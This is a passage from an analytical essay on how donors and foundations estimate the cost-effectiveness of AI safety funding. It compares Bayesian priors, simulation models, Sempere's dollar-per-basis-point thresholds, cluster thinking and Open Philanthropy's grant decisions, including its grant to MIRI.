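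Global health scored poorly on its direct effects, but cash transfers also affect the far future. Dickens put those far-future effects at about 1,000 units after applying the prior. If he used the same inputs for both figures, AI safety research comes out only about ten times as good as cash transfers. The two estimates are this close largely because both start from a prior with a median of 100.

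### Good news that lowers the score

Dickens later used a web version of the model to choose a charity, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, ranked first. Carl Shulman, who had worked at MIRI, tested the result by changing the inputs.

One input was the number of people who would switch to meat grown from cells if they could buy it. Dickens had entered a range of 500 million to 2 billion, and the Institute scored 9,375 for its direct effects. When Shulman raised the top of the range to 6 billion, the score fell to 1,855, even though the new range allowed for more people switching. When he also lowered the bottom to 100 million, the score fell to 138.

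The first change raises the middle of the range by a factor of only 1.7, from 1 billion to about 1.7 billion. But it nearly doubles the error in this input, from 0.23 to 0.42 orders of magnitude, so the formula pulls the result closer to the prior. Dickens answered that a wider range does make an estimate more likely to be too high, though he allowed that his model might exaggerate this. His answer would be right if the range described measurement noise, but the range is somebody's considered opinion, so applying the prior to it is a form of the double discounting that Kaas warned about.

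Another of Shulman's changes reversed the recommendation by itself. The model put the number of people whose values would shape the future at 1 to 2 billion. Shulman raised the upper bound to 200 billion, because later generations will have more control over the beings they create, and the Institute no longer ranked first.

Shulman thought a prior should apply to particular inputs instead of the final score. For example, a donor judging research on meat substitutes could estimate its chance of success from how often scientific projects and start-ups succeed, and not lower that estimate just because success would do so much good. He also advised estimating the size of the future separately and having different people model the same charity in different ways. GiveWell's cuts to individual inputs follow a similar principle. This approach avoids the strange result with meat substitutes but is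 hard to apply to AI safety.

Dickens agreed that nobody should trust the model completely and said he had no idea whether its figures for the far future were better than the raw ones. He still preferred the adjusted figures for direct effects.

### The Oxford Prioritisation Project

In 2017 a group in Oxford built models of four organisations and used them to award a grant. The candidates were MIRI; 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities; and StrongMinds, which treats depression in Africa. The group measured benefits in years of healthy human life or their equivalent. Its model of MIRI used some inputs from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and assumed that the far future would contain about 10¹⁷ years of human life.

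The raw estimate for MIRI was 2.05 billion healthy years per $10,000. Applying the group's prior cut this to 181, a factor of about 11 million. 80,000 Hours scored 1,038 and got the money, and MIRI came second. MIRI's adjusted figure still works out to about $55 per healthy year, which compares well with the roughly $100 that GiveWell's best charities spend to save a year of life.

The order of the group's top two candidates depended on the width of the prior, which the group set with a number called the scale parameter. MIRI would have beaten 80,000 Hours if that number had been above about 1.09. One team member thought it was reasonable to base the middle of the prior on cash transfers, as Dickens had done, but knew of no principled way to choose the width.

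A reader of *Four quantitative models, aggregation, and final decision* objected that somebody who has found a good malaria charity and then hears the arguments about existential risk should suspect that they have been looking in the wrong place. With this prior, they would instead go on as if they had heard nothing. The reader is right that a prior shouldn't make a donor ignore an argument. However, a donor could accept that the stakes are enormous and still doubt that MIRI can affect them.

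The group also used judgement to decide which charities to put through the formula. It had planned to choose its shortlist systematically but found this too difficult, so it relied on a mixture of hunches and intellectual interest. It then replaced the Good Food Institute with Animal Charity Evaluators because the Institute was too hard to model. One reader saw this as a bias towards whatever is easy to measure. The model of the winner counted only new donations through Giving What We Can and relied on 80,000 Hours's own figures.

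A reader who had built their own model asked why the future should contain 10¹⁷ years of life rather than 10¹¹ or 10⁵⁰. Counting future people at all is a moral choice that accounts for most of the raw estimate, but applying the prior removed nearly all of its effect.

The group wanted to produce arguments that weigh considerations against one another, because it thought effective altruists already had plenty that only list them. According to the *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, few people seem to have read the models. One member later agreed that the grant had been too small to justify the effort, because the two most committed people alone had spent 800 hours on the project. Another member thought building the MIRI model had been a good way to learn why AI safety matters, but would not use such a model to decide whether to donate to MIRI. They would rather have spent the time on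 evidence that doesn't fit into a formula.

The second member also suggested improving the prior by checking which one would have best predicted the impact of charities in earlier years. This could work for a charity that distributes nets. But a reader replied that after ten years, people might know whether MIRI had published useful research, but not whether its funding had taken money away from better research elsewhere.

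### Thousands of possible outcomes

In 2023, Rethink Priorities released a model that uses simulations instead of single figures. The user gives a range of values for each input. The model draws one value from each range, calculates what the project would achieve, and repeats this 150,000 times. Whether the project works is also random, so most simulations of work to prevent extinction show no effect, a few show humanity surviving because of it, and a few show the project causing extinction.

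For a very uncertain project, even 150,000 simulations are too few. When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, the average benefit of work on existential risk switched between positive and negative from one set of simulations to the next. The average became stable only after billions of simulations.

Suppose, for example, that a project prevents extinction in 11 of every million simulations and causes it in 9, so that it does good on balance. A set of 150,000 simulations will contain about three of these events on average. By chance, the harmful events will outnumber the helpful ones in about 31% of sets and equal them in another 24%. A billion simulations would contain about 11,000 helpful events and 9,000 harmful ones, and chance would almost never make the harmful events more numerous. Rethink Priorities' model is less stable than this example because the value of survival also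 varies enormously between simulations.

Running more simulations removes this kind of noise but doesn't make the inputs more accurate. Two inputs largely determine the value of preventing extinction: how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. If the user includes even a small chance of rapid expansion, the expected value becomes enormous. The value of an individual life makes little difference. The model's default settings avoid much of this problem by counting only the next thousand years.

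The model also draws each input independently. Nobody knows whether projects are more likely to backfire in the same worlds where humanity would expand quickly, but Rethink Priorities warned that if they are, the expected value could become massively negative.

This model has no prior over charities. *Causes and uncertainty*, the Rethink Priorities series that introduced the model, includes an estimate of how uncertainty grows over time, which a Bayesian could use to give less weight to distant effects. Rethink Priorities has considered adding such a discount. Its staff said in 2026 that the discount should differ between the 501st year and the millionth, and that they had no good sense of how large it should be.

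### The 2026 version

In May, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among causes. It also launched the Donor Compass, a public tool that lets people enter their own views. The model covers eight funds, including Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, which pays for AI safety work. (Longview has given grants to Rethink Priorities.) The model scores each fund by multiplying its effect in each of six periods by how much the donor cares about that period and that kind of benefit.

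Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* describes an example donor who cares only about people and weights effects more than 500 years away a tenth as much as immediate ones. The first column below uses plain expected value. The second uses an "upside sceptical" rule, which gives the best 2.5% of simulated outcomes less weight the more extreme they are, and gives the top 0.1% no weight.

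| Fund | Expected value | Upside sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

GiveWell's score hardly changes, but the other three are now rated as harmful, because the rule reduces the weight of extremely good outcomes but not extremely bad ones. Suppose a project saves a million years of life in 2% of simulations, destroys a million in 1%, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 years. The rule leaves the successes, which are the top 2% of outcomes, with about 3.5% of their weight on average, and counts the failures in full. The project's score falls to about −9,500, although it is twice as likely to help as to harm.

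A donor may have good reasons to distrust the model's extreme benefits, but its extreme harms come from the same guesses about the future. Karnofsky's adjustment would shrink both, so the upside-sceptical rule is a poor substitute for a prior, at least for projects that can backfire.

The AI fund's expected value of 1.1 × 10³⁰ may be a small difference between much larger benefits and harms. If the sceptical score consists almost entirely of harm, the simulated harms come to about 2.7 × 10³¹, so the benefits must be about 2.8 × 10³¹. Lowering the estimated benefits by about 4% would then make the fund harmful in expectation. Part of the difference may also be noise, because the earlier model needed billions of simulations to settle the sign of such a difference, and Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* mentions only thousands to millions.

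### Combining different views

In another example, a donor who is unsure which rule to use gives the sceptical rule 80% credence and plain expected value 20%. If the donor splits a $10 million budget in proportion to credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. If the donor averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far larger than any score for GiveWell. The AI fund's average would be about −2 × 10³¹, and it is negative whenever the sceptical rule has more than about 4% credence. The AI fund receives nothing in any of the published examples.

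Under plain expected value, the AI fund scores higher than GiveWell at any realistic weight on the distant future. The two scores become equal only if the donor lowers the weight on effects after 500 years from 0.1 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. Rethink Priorities therefore combines 14 sets of views when it allocates its own fund. Five of these sets, which together have 30% of the credence, ignore everything after the first hundred years. The model also assumes that the present danger is temporary, which Thorstad showed is essential for very large values.

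Some inputs matter less than they seem to. The group cuts the value of work outside AI by 40% because AI might disrupt that work. A staff member chose the figure after informally asking several people. One reader doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare when AI might soon change everything. According to the reply, raising the cut to 90% would not give AI safety much more, because the result also depends on attitudes to risk and on how the model combines the different views. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* lists the value of animals, attitudes to risk and cluelessness about the future as at least as important as cost-effectiveness. The group had already used the model to distribute more than $700,000 when it promised a detailed sensitivity analysis, which would show how much each of these matters.

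### What a prior would do to the 2026 figures

Dickens's prior is easy to apply to the AI fund's expected value. If we assume that GiveWell's grants do ten times as much good as cash, with an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the AI fund's raw estimate is about 5 × 10²⁶ times as good as cash. The table gives medians, using a log-normal prior centred on cash with a spread of half an order of magnitude.

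| Error in the AI fund's estimate | AI fund, adjusted | GiveWell, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 37 | 5.4 |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 2.6 | 5.4 |

The AI fund and GiveWell are about equal if the AI estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1,000. An estimate that depends on how fast people will settle other galaxies is probably less accurate than that, so a donor with this prior should choose GiveWell. With a prior twice as wide, the AI fund would be ahead even in the last row, at about 37 against GiveWell's 8. Neither calculation allows for the possibility that the AI fund does harm.

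The final table compares the models' results for AI safety or, in the 2023 model, existential risk in general. Only the first two adjusted estimates use a prior over charities.

| Model | Raw estimate | Adjusted estimate | Most sensitive input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens, AI safety research | 100 times the figure for animal advocacy | Half the figure for animal advocacy | Assumed error in the estimate |
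| Oxford Prioritisation Project, MIRI | 2.05 billion healthy years per $10,000 | 181 healthy years per $10,000 | Width of the prior |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023, existential risk | Very high, but 150,000 simulations can't settle the sign | None | How long humanity lasts and how fast it expands |
| Rethink Priorities, 2026, Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ (upside-sceptical rule) | Weight on the best 2.5% of outcomes |

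## How funders decide without a number they trust

A full cost-effectiveness model depends so heavily on its prior and on guesses about what a grant achieves that most AI safety funders don't rely on one alone to make decisions, but they still have to choose between projects. Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) reviews ten ways of setting a funding bar for work on existential risk. Sempere wrote it for the charity evaluator SoGive a few years before publishing it, so some of its funding figures are old.

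| Method | What goes in | Main difficulty | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Worlds with and without the project | There is only one world | No |
| Shapley values | Outcomes for every combination of contributors | This takes even more worlds | No |
| Natural experiments | For example, applicants just above and just below a fellowship's cut-off | Too few cases | No |
| Direct estimate of risk removed | A guess for each step from the project to a lower risk | Even the estimator may not trust the result | Maybe |
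| Relative comparison | Several people's views of how much better one project is than another | Slow, and hard for outsiders to follow | Maybe |
| Intermediate outputs | Papers, insights or policy work, adjusted for quality | Different outputs have no common unit | Yes |
| Sanity checks and thresholds | Prices that would settle the decision | Many projects fall in between | Yes |
| Other funders' bars | What another funder pays for | That funder has its own beliefs and limits | Not really |
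| Expert intuition | A grantmaker's judgement | Only as good as the expert | In moderation |
| Scoring rubrics | Points on a checklist | Twice the points is not twice the value | No |

Shapley values divide the credit for a result by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. If a campaign succeeds only because two funders both paid for it, each gets half the credit, whereas separate trials of each funder's contribution would credit each with the whole success. Nobody can calculate these values for existential risk, but Sempere advised lowering an estimate when a project's success depends on many other people.

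He preferred intermediate outputs because an evaluator can observe them. They are useful if more output means proportionally less risk. That is doubtful for research, where one idea may matter more than a hundred papers. Thresholds require less precision, since a funder doesn't need an exact figure to judge a project that is obviously excellent or useless.

Sempere first wanted to use the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many AI safety grants, as a benchmark. He gave up the idea partly because the fund spent only about an hour on each grant. Funders who copy one another can also get stuck, each withholding money because the other has not given any.

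### A price for removing risk

Sempere thought that donors often confuse what a reduction in risk is worth with what they should pay for it. He estimated, for example, that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy excellent ones for under $500. Comparing the worth of a reduction in risk with the price of saving a life through bednets helps a donor choose between bednets and AI safety. A donor choosing between two AI safety projects should look for the cheapest reduction, however valuable both projects are.

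He expressed his thresholds in dollars per basis point, which is 0.01 percentage points of risk, or 100 microdooms.

| Threshold | Median cost per basis point | Cost per microdoom | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | $4.2 million | $42,000 | Fund anything cheaper enthusiastically |
| Technical AI safety research | $27 million | $270,000 | Fund anything cheaper |
| Largest conceivable effort | $3.2 billion | $32 million | Reject anything more expensive |

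For the ambitious threshold, he assumed that funders spend all their money and remove all the risk. If they have $8 billion and the risk is 15%, they pay about $5 million per basis point of risk removed. This shows what they could afford, but not that anyone can reduce the risk at that price. The threshold rises with funders' wealth. If a tenth of the $112 billion that Anthropic's founders have promised went to existential risk, the threshold would more than double.

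For the largest effort, Sempere imagined tens of millions of people working for years to bring the risk from 100% to zero. Paying 30 million people $60,000 a year for 16 years costs about $29 trillion, or $2.9 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. He saw a higher price as a sign of gross inefficiency or of Pascal's mugging. Greaves and MacAskill assume that AI safety spending costs $100 million per microdoom, or $10 billion per basis point, which is about three times this limit. They could still call the spending worthwhile because so many future lives are at stake, but Sempere would tell the donor to find a cheaper way of protecting those lives.

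Sempere's middle threshold is the cost of the AI safety community divided by the risk it has removed, which he put at between 0.01% and 2%. The cost per basis point ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. Its mean is about $94 billion, because the cost is enormous in the few simulations where the community achieved almost nothing. Averaging the risk removed per dollar instead, which is what a donor wants to maximise, gives about $7.4 million per basis point. The model also leaves out possible harm. Sempere noted that the rationality community, which overlaps with AI safety, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

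### One long chain or many weak reasons

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky described cluster thinking, a way of deciding that limits the influence of any single estimate. It involves considering what several perspectives would recommend and giving more weight to the perspectives that are less likely to change with further study. Sequence thinking, by contrast, involves putting a best guess for every question into one model and accepting the result.

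He compared a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate once for weak evidence and again for doubts about the organisation. The space estimate is cut by 95% for speculative calculations, 75% for a weaker organisation, 80% for unfavourable expert opinion and 95% for the poor record of similar charities. Together these cuts divide the space estimate by 8,000, compared with 4 for the vaccine estimate, so the space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's. Salamon's estimate for AI risk research was 8,000 times the figure for aid, so AI risk research would still rank higher after the same cuts.

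A cluster thinker counts the space charity's enormous estimate as only one weak reason to favour it. They prefer the vaccine charity, which has a good estimate too, as well as a better organisation, expert support and a better record. They give a very uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

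One reason to decide this way is that a single wrong estimate can make the result of a long calculation badly wrong. Robin Hanson argued for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, from ten propositions, each of which he thought was 50% to 80% likely. At 65% each, the probability that all ten hold is 1.3%. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the result falls to about 1 in 5 million. Karnofsky also pointed out that good forecasting systems combine several models and don't let one outlier dominate. A model that differs from the rest by a factor of 10¹⁰ probably contains a coding error.

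He admitted that cluster thinking can look strange, since "this charity seems better run" may count as much as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". It is also hard to argue with, because nobody writes down how much weight each consideration gets. He recommended sequence thinking for discussion and for finding new ideas, and cluster thinking for the final choice. To change a cluster thinker's mind, someone has to make an argument less uncertain, not just show that it has no obvious flaw.

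Cluster thinking works badly when the perspectives are not independent. In 2012, AI risk sounded absurd, few experts endorsed the Singularity Institute, and respectable institutions ignored the subject. These three objections could all have arisen because hardly any experts had studied the question.

### How Karnofsky came to fund AI safety

Karnofsky eventually decided that this was roughly what had happened. He had assumed that AI experts had strong arguments against the Institute but weren't bothering to make them, and had guessed that these arguments concerned his distinction between tools and agents. He described the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on AI and got the impression that their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the risk, and were mostly uninterested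 in it or afraid of looking unserious.

When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, since its message was close to what MIRI had been saying for years. Instead, it drew a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed there was a problem. Karnofsky saw no researcher use the argument about tools. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. By early 2015 he had concluded that no established field contained the relevant experts.

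By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025.

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority. He judged causes by their importance, how neglected they were, and how much a funder could achieve, but did not calculate how much risk a dollar would remove. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution would arrive within 20 years, and was much more confident that the chance was at least 1%. His biggest doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so early. Conversations about specific technical problems had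 persuaded him that they could, and he thought supporting more researchers would help even if their first projects failed.

Much of this follows from the 2011 argument, which never ruled out existential risk as a cause. Karnofsky had since spent years reducing his uncertainty about it. He continued to reject arguments that relied on an infinitesimal chance of success, but had found that key people at MIRI usually argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. He still thought that donors with little time could reasonably prefer GiveWell's top charities.

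But he also changed the assumptions behind his prior. He had believed that people rarely do much good unless they can try something, see the result and adjust. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science, he found that more successes than he expected had begun with reasoning and little feedback. He had also been suspicious of simple arguments with strange conclusions, but now thought they deserved serious attention until somebody found a flaw. The formula for shrinking estimates can't produce this change, because it takes the prior as given. Beckstead's objection that nobody may have been able to predict those successes also applies to the new evidence.

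In 2016, Open Philanthropy named its approach "hits-based giving". It would fund projects that were more than 90% likely to fail if a few successes could make up for the failures, and it would not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement. Its staff often consider how much good a project would do if it achieved all its goals, and how much damage it could do if it was misguided, rather than assigning a probability to every outcome. A project's best case gives little indication of how likely it is to succeed, so staff have to judge that themselves.

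When funders rely on judgement, it matters more who is judging. Karnofsky acknowledged that staff were often friends with the people they might fund, and thought that avoiding all such conflicts would mean giving up too many good grants. He left in April 2024 to work on AI risk at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute (*Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, 2024), and later joined Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he estimated a roughly 50% chance that things go well even if people stay reckless.

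### The grant to MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy also had to decide whether to fund MIRI, which then spent about $2 million a year. MIRI submitted five recent results from Agent Foundations, its main research programme, which was highly theoretical. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour results by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics shared the reviewing. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research, and the team then met for a day.

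The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. This reservation has held up well, since the leading AI systems of 2026 all use deep learning.

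MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence about MIRI's progress. But a group that had achieved nothing could have made the same prediction, so the prediction wasn't a reason to give MIRI credit.

Open Philanthropy turned down a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000. It had several reasons for giving anything at all:

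- It was unsure of its own assessment, and the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, Paul Christiano, tended to be the most optimistic.
- MIRI could bring more researchers into a small field, and its unusual pessimism added a different point of view.
- Some of its staff were starting a new programme based on machine learning.
- It had explained the problem of giving AI the right goals in detail as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention.
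- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

This is close to cluster thinking, since no single reason had to justify the grant. The first three reasons concern what more money might achieve, while the last two are mostly about rewarding work that MIRI had already done. Rewarding past work may encourage others, but it doesn't show what more money will achieve.

The review also could not test whether the grant was better than bednets. At $5,000 per life, $500,000 spent on bednets saves 100 people, so for a donor who counts only present lives, the grant had to lower the risk of extinction by one in 80 million to match that. No reviewer can tell an effect that small from zero by reading papers. But the reviewers could judge whether MIRI's research looked better or worse than other AI safety research, and they were fairly clear about that.

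### Splitting the budget

A large funder can avoid some comparisons by dividing its money first. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Each prioritizes one of global health, preventing global catastrophes, scientific progress, and animals. Coefficient Giving bases each worldview's share on how credible it finds that worldview overall, and AI safety competes mainly with other work on catastrophes. In 2026, it set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations, regardless of any estimate for AI safety.

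Funders have some reason to split their money between areas because the best opportunities in each run out, but this justifies only a small split when one area looks far better. If the good done in each area rises with the logarithm of spending, and AI safety counts for 1,000 times as much as bednets, the best division of $1 billion gives bednets only about $1 million. Coefficient Giving accepts that diminishing returns matter less when one worldview looks overwhelmingly better. It relies more on the claim that worldviews have no common scale, so nobody can say that AI safety counts for 1,000 times as much. It calls this claim controversial, and accepts that splitting won't maximise the good done by any single standard.

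Each worldview's share of the budget depends on how the funder separates one worldview from another. If the funder gives three worldviews equal shares and then divides one of them in two, that view's total share grows from a third to a half, although nothing about the world has changed. Funders can correct for this, and Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that splitting a budget did not have to mean equal shares. But Coefficient Giving has no precise formula for the split, and it thinks smaller donors can reasonably support a single area. Splitting the budget also doesn't settle which AI safety project to choose.

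### Comparing AI safety grants today

Coefficient Giving does set a numerical bar for global health grants. According to its *Cost-Effectiveness*, a grant should usually provide a year of healthy life for every $50. In a simplified example, a team wants $350,000 to develop a portable scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimate the chances that regulators will approve the scanner, use it and reduce the lead in paint, and conclude that the grant would save about 23,000 healthy years, at $15 each.

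Its staff could apply the same bar to AI. If everyone alive has 40 healthy years left on average, removing one microdoom saves an expected 320,000 healthy years, and they could spend up to $16 million on it. But it is hard to know how many microdooms a grant removes. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that for goals like reducing the risk of a global catastrophe, a formal estimate for each grant is "less illuminating". It relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and stack ranking, which means ordering the possible grants and funding them from the top. A ranking can show which of two projects is better, but not whether either is more cost-effective than bednets.

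In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone published figures for AI safety charities, such as an estimate that a $10 million donation would lower extinction risk by 0.01% to 0.1%. Dickens answered that there was no GiveWell for AI safety, because nobody could produce such a figure with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said rough estimates were possible, but readers would disagree about the inputs, and different inputs would give radically different results. He still thought people should produce more of these estimates. Other readers reminded him that Sempere had published some in 2021.

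Dickens also linked to his own rough model of the value of a test of how AI systems treat animals. One of the people behind the test replied that it had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. Cost is normally the easiest input to check, so an outsider's other guesses could well be further off.

A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, said that it does use cost-effectiveness estimates. Austin, from the funding platform Manifund, thought Longview and Open Philanthropy had little incentive to publish theirs, because they would get money anyway and publishing could only expose them to criticism. In a small field, criticising people one knows is also uncomfortable. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that estimates go out of date quickly. An election can ruin the prospects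 of a group that works with one party, and research topics fall out of fashion within a few years, whereas one of the studies GiveWell relies on took eight years.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested publishing estimates of what an extra million dollars would achieve under stated assumptions. That would suit donors who have already chosen AI safety, because they could pick the assumptions closest to their own. In April 2026, Austin reported that Manifund had published one analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and had no others planned. YouTubers may have been a practical place to start because an audience is easier to count than a reduction in risk.

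### What past grants achieved

A funder that can't estimate results in advance might still learn from them afterwards. Coefficient Giving's grant investigators forecast their projects' chances of success and track how the forecasts turn out. Dewey, in *Potential risks from advanced AI*, was not certain that growing the field was the right strategy, but valued growth as something people could measure. The field has grown a great deal, but its growth doesn't measure how much safer anyone is as a result.

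*Hits-Based Giving*, by Coefficient Giving, lists successes in protein design, housing reform and farm animal welfare. In protein design, Coefficient Giving's funding helped David Baker's laboratory develop AI tools, and Baker later shared a Nobel Prize. The failures and disappointments include genetic technology against malaria, which has not yet saved lives, and a campaign for pandemic preparedness that won little of the funding it sought. None of the examples comes from AI safety. Elsewhere, Coefficient Giving says that it "jumpstarted" that field from 2015 and that its grantees did important work, but this describes activity rather than a reduction in risk.

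Coefficient Giving also suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. Karnofsky's 2011 argument did not rely on this bias. A funder can check its own forecasts for optimism, but it may not be able to tell from records of housing or health grants how much to correct a forecast about AI safety.

*How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 for a study of how often hits-based grants succeed. Even a simple count could be informative, because if one grant in 100 is a hit, there is only about a 5% chance of finding none among 300. But in AI safety, somebody would first have to recognise a hit, which is as hard as telling whether a person's work prevented a nuclear war. Sempere thought the Long-Term Future Fund's record was not great, but he based this on unpublished research and suggested that readers look through its largest grants themselves.

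MIRI's early work has been assessed in unusual detail. In 2012, Karnofsky thought giving MIRI money would probably do more harm than good. Four years later, his organisation credited MIRI with drawing attention to a neglected problem and with inspiring or helping other useful researchers. It said these effects would have been hard to predict, and a donor in 2011 who looked only at MIRI's technical results would have missed them. But some of that attention may have encouraged people to build advanced AI sooner, and nobody has worked out which effect was larger.
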